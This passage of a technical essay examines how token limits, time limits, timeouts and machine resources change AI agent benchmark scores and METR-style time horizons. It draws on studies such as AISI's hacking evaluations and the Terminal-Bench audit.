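The threshold is strict for the amount of data. g is below 1 when the success rate gains less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. SWE-Bench Pro has 500 runs per feedback condition (five on each of 100 tasks), so 0.3 points is one and a half runs. Two runs that succeed in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as still rising. This probably explains the inconsistent results on that benchmark, where the curve for Opus 4.5 was still rising only without feedback and the curve for Opus 4.6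 only with it. FrontierMath has only 60 runs per condition, so a single late success makes g about 5.5.

An evaluator who uses the test should therefore put an error range around g, for instance by recalculating it many times on random resamples of the tasks. Looking at more than the last doubling would also help, because the success rate on a few hard tasks can rise in steps, and a curve that is flat between 5 and 10 million tokens may rise again at 20 million.

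A curve can also flatten because something other than the token limit ends the runs. McFadyen and colleagues' harness stopped a run when a separate model judged that the agent had submitted equivalent answers at least three times in a row. Without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs used up their token budget, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.8% on FrontierMath, 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and none on HealthBench. A higher token limit could not have changed the other runs. On the flat part of the SWE-Bench Pro curve, most agents had stopped well short of 30 million tokens. A harness that pushed them to start afresh might have produced a different curve, although stopping an agent that repeats itself is sensible and most of these agents probably had nothing new to try.

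### Reaching the limit doesn't mean the limit caused the failure

A limit isn't necessarily too tight just because most failed runs ended at it, so counting those runs instead of plotting the curve can mislead. A joint exercise by government AI institutes provides an example.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional competitions, and Intercode has 79 easier tasks. The institutes ran each task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, repeated most of the tests at 5 million, and replayed the finished runs at limits from 10,000 tokens upwards.

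| Share of failed runs that reached the limit | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | about 81% | 19% |
| Intercode | about 22% | about 4% |

When the institutes doubled Model E's token budget on Cybench, its success rate hardly changed, even though the first row suggests it badly needed more tokens. On both sets of tasks, the two models' success rates had nearly levelled off before 1 million tokens.

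According to the run records, Model E produced nearly the same reasoning on consecutive turns in 55% of its runs across both sets of tasks, compared with under 4% for Model F. In one run, Model E announced that it was giving up, failed to do so, and announced it again on the next turn. Model F usually managed to give up, long before the limit. The difference between 81% and 19% mostly reflects how the two models fail, and is little evidence of whether either needed a larger budget.

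These results are consistent with AISI's. The exercise stopped at 5 million tokens, a tenth of AISI's limit, and no institute ran Model F on Cybench at 5 million. The two unnamed models also behaved much like the older ones AISI had described. Results on the same benchmark can differ considerably between models. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 39 Cybench tasks, its success rate was 55.6% with runs cut off at $0.80 and 74.4% with the full budget of $2.10.

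When many runs end at the token limit, an evaluator should check how the success rate changes with the number of tokens used. If runs are still succeeding just below the limit, a higher limit will probably produce more successes. If the last success came at about a fifth of the limit, as it did for Model E, the money is better spent on something other than raising the limit.

### Attack and defence

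Kassianik and colleagues argue that more spending helps with attack much more than with defence. Besides Cybench, they used BOTS v1, in which an agent searches security logs to answer 31 questions about two break-ins at a fictional company. The agents ran three times on each task, usually with a limit of $2.10. The table compares the scores of runs cut off at $0.80 with those of the same runs in full.

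| Model | Cybench (attack) | BOTS v1 (defence) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the argument, since it gained more on defence than on attack. In the two cases where a model already scored over 90% at $0.80, it gained less than 3 points, perhaps only because it had little left to gain. Without those two cases, the contrast between attack and defence depends mainly on DeepSeek v4 Flash.

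For that model, Kassianik and colleagues also ran BOTS v1 again with a limit of $4.20. The score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an error range on the difference of about −5 to +7 points. This was a weak test of spending, because the runs with the doubled limit cost slightly less in total ($39.29 compared with $43.50). A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 runs, up from 8 at the lower budget, so it may have stopped some agents before they could use the extra money.

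The models may also have memorized some of the answers. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and when given only the questions and no tools, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Giving a memorized answer takes very few tokens, which would make the curve rise early and then flatten regardless of how tokens affect real investigations.

Kassianik and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. On Cybench, spending more gives the agent more attempts to recover from a false start. On BOTS v1, they found that it often led to more searches after the agent had missed the important field in the logs. But the evidence comes from a handful of models and one old set of questions, so I would treat the explanation as a hypothesis about some defensive tasks rather than a general difference between attack and defence.

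### Longer reasoning can lower accuracy

The studies above vary how long an agent may continue. Users can also set a model's reasoning effort, which changes how much it thinks before each response. Raising either can increase token use, and people sometimes cite results about effort as evidence about limits. But a higher limit doesn't by itself make a model think for longer, especially if the model isn't told about the limit.

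*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of longer reasoning lowering accuracy. The researchers built tasks in which they expected extra reasoning to hurt. In one, the model had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or pieces of code. The answer was always two. When the prompts asked Claude Opus 4 for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% with the irrelevant code.

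DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30%, but in a different kind of comparison. Gema and colleagues did not specify how long the model should reason, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The drop didn't appear when they controlled the length. The model may have reasoned for longer because its reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case cutting it short would not have helped.

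They found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and their tasks required single answers rather than agent runs. The results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not that it often does.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in agents using Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, across various harnesses and benchmarks. Higher effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, accuracy would still improve by chance in about half of the comparisons, so this result is better evidence that the effect is weak than that it is harmful.

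Newer models, by contrast, mostly score higher with more reasoning. In *OccuBench* (2026), which simulates professional work, GPT-5.2 rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 70.2% at low effort to 73.8% at maximum. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at maximum. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

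*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort while failing some that they had solved at lower effort. A success curve can't show these reversals, because every task that an agent has solved by 2 million tokens still counts as solved at 10 million. Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, so an evaluator comparing effort settings has to run the agent several times at each one.

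The two controls also interact, because higher effort uses more tokens per turn and the same limit then allows fewer turns. A curve drawn at one effort setting therefore doesn't apply to another. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning per model call at the amount where accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. Their agents still gained 11.9 points on that benchmark from a larger budget for the whole run, because they could go back and answer again.

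## Token limits and the longest tasks

A low token limit mostly causes agents to fail long tasks, but a success curve doesn't show this because it averages over all the tasks in a benchmark. A task that takes a skilled person 12 hours usually involves more reading, more commands and more mistakes to correct than one that takes 15 minutes, so an agent needs more tokens to finish it. If every task has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can use up to 10 million tokens per hour of human work on the 15-minute task but only about 208,000 on the 12-hour task.

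A low token limit matters most in evaluations that measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, because the limit can stop runs in which the model would have completed longer tasks.

### How evaluators calculate a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

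To calculate a horizon, METR first times skilled people on each task or asks experts for an estimate. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's probability of success, and β sets how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

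The curve doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Performance therefore improves less when a higher limit moves a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than when it moves one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

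### How a limit shortens the horizon

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses T for the point at which the agent would finish and C for the point at which the evaluator stops it. The evaluator observes only the smaller of the two, min(T, C), so a run stopped at 2.5 million tokens shows only that T is larger than 2.5 million.

Such a run normally counts as a failure when a time horizon is calculated. The invented example below shows how this affects the fitted curve. An agent makes 50 runs at each of four task lengths, and the upper rows show how many succeed.

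| Human time | No limit | Loose limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fitted 50% horizon** | 4 h | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 12 min |
| **Fitted 80% horizon** | 1 h | 1 h 5 min | 35 min |

The agent is the same in every column. The tight limit cuts its 50% horizon by 70%, even though the agent does just as well on the 15-minute tasks.

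The loose limit removes only successes on the 16-hour tasks, yet the 80% horizon rises by five minutes. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so the curve has to fall more steeply to get close to zero at 16 hours, and this lifts it slightly at the short end. Conversely, METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model improves on tasks it rarely solves. An evaluator who looks only at the 80% horizon could therefore miss that a limit is cutting off the longest tasks.

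Statistical methods for censored data can treat a stopped run as one that needed more than the limit, instead of as a failure. But if every run on the 16-hour tasks reaches the limit, the data contain no information about what would have happened afterwards. The evaluator then needs some longer runs, or an assumption about how the curve continues.

Censoring affects the human times too. Some of the people METR hired failed to finish their tasks, and METR left those attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If it had treated a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, its estimates of task length would have been longer, and the models' horizons probably would have been too.

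### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared the time humans need with token use on 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. It measured token use as the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task. The METR data came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the hacking data from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Longer tasks needed more tokens even by this measure, so wasteful agents can't fully explain the increase.

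This also helps explain why success rates rise smoothly with the logarithm of the token budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore has a rough token threshold. If a benchmark's thresholds span a wide range, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve a few more tasks.

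AISI describes the number of tokens a task needs as a power law in the time the task takes a person, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent is b, a task that takes a person k times as long needs about k^b times as many tokens. This power law doesn't agree with AISI's rounded figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

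| Increase in human time | Increase in tokens, exponent 0.7 | Increase in tokens, exponent 1.0 | Increase in AISI's rounded costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 18 times | 60 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 hour to a 40-hour week | 13 times | 40 times | about 1,000 times |

Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even going from 9,000 tokens to 1 million is an increase of 111 times.

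AISI may have fitted human time as a function of tokens, rather than the reverse. An exponent of 0.7 would then mean that tokens rise with human time to the power of about 1.4, and the two steps in the table would multiply token use by about 350 and 190. These multiples are closer to what the rounded costs imply, but still too low. This reading also conflicts somewhat with the rest of AISI's account, which plots tokens against human time and describes them as rising in proportion. AISI lists the detailed work as forthcoming, so it remains unclear which way the fit was done.

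The token budget for a long task depends heavily on how token use is assumed to scale with task length. If an agent needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, a 40-hour task would need about 26 million with an exponent of 0.7 and 80 million with an exponent of 1.0. Scaling up by AISI's rounded costs would give 2 billion.

Other data suggest an exponent below 1, at least for the tokens a model writes. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 3,840 AI attempts at 50 mathematical programming problems. They based human time on the five fastest solvers of each problem and calculated a model's tokens per correct answer, counting all the tokens it generated. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations with usable data, including 0.64 for GPT-5.4 and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6. These fits exclude problems that a model solved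 less than half the time. When they included problems with success rates down to 25%, GPT-5.4's exponent rose to 0.75.

Those figures include only generated tokens, while AISI's limits also count re-sent input, which can grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the number of turns grew as human time to the power 0.7, total tokens would grow as human time to the power of about 1.4, or less with compaction. So two evaluators could measure different exponents for the same model if they counted different tokens or used different harnesses.

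AISI's method could also distort the slope. A task appears in the comparison only if an agent solved it, and no agent can use more tokens than its limit allows. The long tasks that need the most tokens are therefore missing, which makes the slope look flatter. But hard tasks have fewer successful runs from which to pick the one that used the fewest tokens, which makes the slope look steeper.

The time a human needs for an individual task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared experts' difficulty ratings with the tokens that agents used on SWE-bench Verified and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. On 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's trend because Bai and colleagues' tasks cover a much narrower range of lengths, so differences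 between tasks of similar length can easily hide the effect of length.

Newer models may also need far fewer tokens. AISI's hacking suite contains six tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). If the human times are right, these models needed at most about 310,000 tokens per hour of human work, well below the "millions" in AISI's rounded figures. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit, so the limit explains its earlier failures on that task.

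### Hacking horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI estimated 80% horizons on its hacking tasks at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon for the most capable models of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

These changes are large compared with other effects of the evaluation setup. When METR moved its evaluations from its own harness to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The largest relative changes were about a third, with GPT-4o's 50% horizon falling from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rising from 122 to 164 minutes. AISI's change of budget made horizons six or seven times as long.

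The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 4-hour one, because the longest task in AISI's suite in May was 12 hours. If the suite hadn't changed, the estimate extends the curve beyond any task the models attempted. It also depends on how AISI fitted the curve. If a model solves nearly every task, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall, and an ordinary logistic fit can produce an enormous horizon. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so gives a finite estimate, but that estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

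The 2-hour figure is also puzzling because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks at that limit. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered their fitted curves, or the figure may come from a trend line through several models and describe neither of these two well. I would trust the direction of the change more than its exact size.

The choice of limit also affected the estimated rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the February estimate covers a longer period. By comparison, when AISI left any single model out of the February estimate, the doubling time stayed between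 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A token limit changes the trend because it shortens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. An older model that can't do an eight-hour task at any budget fails whether or not the harness stops it at 2.5 million tokens, but a newer model might have succeeded with more tokens. If the limit shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, each model would look weaker but the doubling time would be the same.

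The steeper trend partly reflects newer models' ability to use more tokens, but using more tokens in total isn't the same as using more per hour of human work. An agent that uses 10 million tokens on a ten-hour task uses them at the same rate as one that uses 1 million on a one-hour task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this distinction and argues that most recent AI progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable increases in spending.

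### Tasks that need tens of millions of tokens or more

The clearest example of a token limit hiding an ability is The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, the newer of two Mythos Preview versions finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An evaluation limited to 2.5 million tokens would have recorded no completions for any model.

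The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models couldn't. That is 400 times AISI's limit of 2.5 million. The model might have made the same progress with fewer tokens, so this figure is a poor basis for estimating how many tokens such long tasks require.

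### Reasons to keep a low limit

AISI knew that its limit of 2.5 million tokens was low when it published its horizons in May 2026, but kept it to compare new models with older ones on the same terms. It also found that, without the limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The low limit and a simple harness made the tasks hard enough to tell the models apart.

A limit of 2.5 million tokens is reasonable for tracking progress, as long as readers understand that the trend shows changes in the length of task a model can complete within that limit. A model can extend its horizon either by solving harder tasks or by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, and the trend combines both kinds of improvement. The limit is much less suitable for comparing results with a danger threshold.

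Using a low limit to make an easy benchmark harder also has a drawback. Models fail because of the limit, but people usually want to know whether the task is beyond them. Longer tasks would solve this properly, but they are expensive to make and to time. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. METR's suite has 31 such tasks, but METR measured human times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also warns that its horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

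Unlike AISI, METR tries to set limits that don't affect the result. Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. METR's current procedure still limits the tokens and time for each run, and METR checks afterwards whether the token budget was large enough.

An agent's overall success rate can level off as the token limit rises, even though the longest tasks still need more tokens. METR's suite has 228 tasks, so if a higher limit let an agent solve three more of the 31 longest, its success rate would rise by almost 10 percentage points on those 31 tasks but by only 1.3 points overall. An evaluator who wants to know whether the limit affects the time horizon should therefore check how success changes with the limit separately for each range of task lengths.

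The limit could also grow with the length of the task. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that an agent's budget on each task doesn't have to match the cost of the human work, but that matching them makes the result easier to interpret. For example, an evaluator could allow $10 per hour of human time, so that a 15-minute task gets $2.50 and a 12-hour task gets $120. But human times for the longest tasks are often guesses, and an underestimate would make the limit too tight.

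METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest amount of money at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount. This avoids choosing a single limit, but the evaluator has to measure how the performance of people and agents improves as they spend more. If the two performance curves have similar slopes, a small error in either can move the crossing point a long way. If the agent is better at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon.

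Shorter runs might be enough for some purposes. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens each could distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per run, could use up to about 27 billion. The team also found that it is hard to predict from limited data which new tasks a new model will solve. Short runs can therefore help an evaluator decide which models to study further, but finding out which of the longest tasks a new model can finish still takes long runs.

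## Time limits and timeouts

Clock time includes both the time a model spends writing and the time the agent spends waiting for a busy model service, a slow test suite or a container (the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands) that hasn't started yet. An agent can therefore fail under a time limit because its provider or its computer is slow, even if every decision it made was right.

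### Where the minutes go

A run's wall-clock time has five main parts: generating text with the model, waiting in the service's request queue, running tools, starting the container, and waiting for the harness to retry after an error.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed 144 runs of Anthropic's Claude Code harness on software engineering tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 through a cloud service and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local machine.

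| Part of the run | Share of clock time |
|---|---|
| Model | 40–45% |
| Starting the container and the agent | 31–48% |
| Tools | 13–24% |

Queueing time was not reported separately, so the model's share presumably includes it. Start-up took so much of the total partly because the runs were short, averaging 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. The same start-up time would take up little of a two-hour run. Start-up also took longer with larger container images, and the images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB.

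The share of time an agent spends waiting for tools depends on the task. In *SPORK* (2026), it was 16% of wall-clock time on simulated customer service, 19% on general research questions and 37% on BrowseComp, where agents search the web for obscure facts. The median tool call on BrowseComp lasted 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more. An agent that makes 40 calls can expect about two this slow, which together take at least 140 seconds, or about 16% of a 15-minute limit.

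The result also depends on when the clock starts. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes environment set-up and the final check from its execution times. *AgentTime* (2026) describes a timer that starts when the agent receives its task and stops when its session ends. The timer runs outside the container so that the agent can't alter the recorded time. If Zheng and colleagues' harness had started a time limit before the container was ready, start-up could have taken up nearly half of a typical run.

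### One solution at two speeds

Suppose an agent needs 40 turns to solve a task and has a 15-minute limit. The model writes 500 tokens per turn, which takes 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second. With 1 second of queueing and 4 seconds of tool use, each turn takes 15 seconds. The table shows three ways a turn could take 25 seconds instead.

| Conditions | Generation | Queueing | Tools | 40 turns | Result |
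|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 1 s | 4 s | 10 min | Pass |
| Model service generates at half speed | 20 s | 1 s | 4 s | 16 min 40 s | Fail |
| Model service is busy | 10 s | 11 s | 4 s | 16 min 40 s | Fail |
| Agent's machine is slow or overloaded | 10 s | 1 s | 14 s | 16 min 40 s | Fail |

At 25 seconds per turn, the harness stops the agent after turn 36. A token limit would affect all four runs equally, because the agent takes the same steps in each. With the prompt sizes from the earlier example, the agent would use about 1.27 million total tokens to finish.

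An evaluator can cause delays by running too many agents at once, because the agents compete for the same processors and allowance of model requests. A limit on working time excludes time spent queueing but still counts time spent on slow generation and slow tools.

When an evaluation limits both time and turns, an agent's speed determines which limit it reaches first. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes tests on SWE-bench Verified in which every model had 250 turns and two hours per task, or 28.8 seconds per turn. Agents that averaged less than that would run out of turns first, and slower agents would run out of time first.

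Wall-clock time varies between runs of the same task, even with the same model and machine. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and the runs lasted 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the agent took a different approach each time. A five-minute limit would have stopped the first run.

### Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times the usual limit

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the people who contributed the tasks set the time limits, based on their own use of time and computing resources. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark's 89 tasks, repaired 28 of them and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. It then compared 19 agents on both versions.

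On version 2.1, more than half of failed runs ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. Each harness ran a different set of models, so these figures don't show which harness is slower.

Terminal-Bench checks whatever state the agent has left behind, so a run can pass even if it times out, as 11.8% of the graded timed-out runs did. Buchanan and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes leaves out the roughly 27% of original runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as a crashed container or an interrupted model service. The breakdown therefore doesn't show everything that can go wrong when a service is slow or unreliable.

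To find out how many failures the time limits had caused, Buchanan and colleagues multiplied them by up to 32 for some agents. At the largest multiple, a 15-minute limit becomes eight hours, although an agent can stop as soon as it finishes.

One of the largest gaps in the results mostly closed when the time limits were 32 times as long. With the usual limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. For GPT-5.4 mini, the longer limits shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly helps GPT-5.4 finish sooner, but someone who saw only the usual scores could conclude that it makes the model much more capable.

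But extra time also allows extra turns and tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether Terminus-2 takes longer over each turn or needs more turns to reach the same result. The difference matters to a buyer who can wait but pays by the token.

With the longest limits, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models, but the agents still left some tasks unsolved. The scores of Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B rose with the limit and then levelled off below those of the stronger models. At the usual limits, timeouts were the most common outcome both for Qwen 3.5 9B and for GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus-2, so one could not have predicted from the share of timeouts how differently the two would respond to more time. GPT-5.4 mini came close to its Codex score, while Qwen 3.5 9B levelled off at a low one.

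In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the usual time limits. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic raised the limits to four hours and included the task repairs then available for version 2.1. With the same changes, GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so these figures don't show how much the extra time contributed. The repairs may account for much of the gain, since Buchanan and colleagues' repairs moved some agents' scores by as much as 12 points with no general increase in time.

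For its test with the usual limits, Anthropic ran the model on a production service, because an agent on a slower service would complete fewer turns before the timeout. This is sensible, but the 82% result therefore reflects the model's performance at that service's speed.

### The 1.5-times rule

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution that is known to be correct. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks with tight limits, they required the time, memory and processor limits to be at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the program that checks it need. If the two need 6 minutes, for example, the time limit must be at least 9 minutes.

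The slack is meant to keep correct solutions from failing because of small delays. Buchanan and colleagues otherwise kept the limits close to what the contributors had chosen, because the limits are part of a task's difficulty. Tuning each limit separately would have required many more runs and more subjective decisions.

Only four of the 28 repaired tasks received a new time limit. Three of these also received rewritten instructions, which makes the effect of the limit hard to isolate. On the fourth, which involves cracking an archive's password, only the time and memory limits changed, and the average pass rate across agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

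The rule leaves enough time for the known solution but not necessarily for a slower valid one. A reference solution is already written, so its running time doesn't include reading the code, trying ideas that fail or waiting for a model. With a 9-minute limit, an agent that eventually runs the same 6 minutes of commands has only 3 minutes for everything else. An agent that chooses a correct method whose commands take 10 minutes will time out even if it chooses that method immediately. Many of the original limits are probably far looser, since the rule only sets a minimum, but timeouts still ended more than half of the failed runs after Buchanan and colleagues applied the rule.

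An evaluator could instead base the limit on how long successful agents take, but the limit would then depend on which agents were available. Buchanan and colleagues prefer to keep the minimum and test how much scores change with more time.

### Memory, processors and infrastructure noise

The machine can affect a score even when the time limit stays the same. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) attributes the difference to how the two systems enforced the benchmark's memory and processor specifications. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allocation, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed theirs briefly.

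Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. It published these figures for three of the levels:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the specified amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
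| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specified amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so agents must have been solving tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and the container runs out of memory during the installation if the limit is tight. Other models write the mathematics themselves with the standard library and need far less memory.

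Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it varied only memory. Providing five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each.

All of these shifts came from changing memory and processor limits. Anthropic didn't vary the time limits, so the study doesn't measure their effect. Some of the 6 points may still have come from the agent having more time to work, because commands finish sooner with more processing power. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model service slows down when it is busy, but Anthropic hasn't measured this.

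For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Anthropic's largest shift is therefore about as big as the largest variation between single runs. Averaging more runs would reduce that variation but not the effect of a small machine. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

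On Terminal-Bench, harness gaps of 20 and 30 points shrank when agents had more time. Those gaps are much larger than any of Anthropic's shifts, but they come from particular pairs of agents and an extreme change in the limit, so they don't show that time usually matters more than memory. Still, a report that documented the machine but not the time limit would omit something important.

### When a single command hangs

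An agent can lose most of its time to one command. It might start a web server that never returns control, or run an installer that waits for someone to type "yes". If this happens 4 minutes into a 15-minute run and the harness has no time limit on individual commands, the agent spends the remaining 11 minutes waiting. With a command limit of 3 minutes, it gets an error 7 minutes into the run and has 8 minutes left to try something else.

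A time limit on each command doesn't help much if the agent keeps repeating the same mistake. Five commands that hang for 3 minutes each use up the full 15 minutes.

The limit can also be too short. A 3-minute limit would not interrupt most shell commands in Zheng and colleagues' runs, which took 4 to 6 seconds on average, but an agent may have good reason to spend 20 minutes compiling a large program or training a model. If the harness kills every command after 3 minutes, the agent has to run that work in the background and check on it later, so the evaluation partly tests its ability to work around the limit. The harness should therefore report that the command ran out of time, and either allow background commands or let the agent request a longer limit. An evaluator can check the setting by running the reference solution through the same tools.

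### TML-bench at 4, 10 and 20 minutes

Pinchuk ran ten open models on TML-bench's four prediction competitions at each of the three time limits, which gives 40 combinations of model and competition. In 23 of them, the median result never got worse as the time limit rose. If time made no difference, the three results would fall in that order by chance about one time in six, or in roughly 7 of the 40. More time therefore seems to help overall, but not reliably.

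Longer time limits sometimes improved results only slightly. On a competition to forecast the number of visitors to shopping streets, MiniMax-M2.1 had the lowest prediction error at every limit. Its error fell from 0.0668 at 240 seconds to 0.0658 at 600 and 0.0655 at 1,200, a total reduction of 2%. GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error of 0.1075 on the same competition with 1,200 seconds, and its results varied widely.

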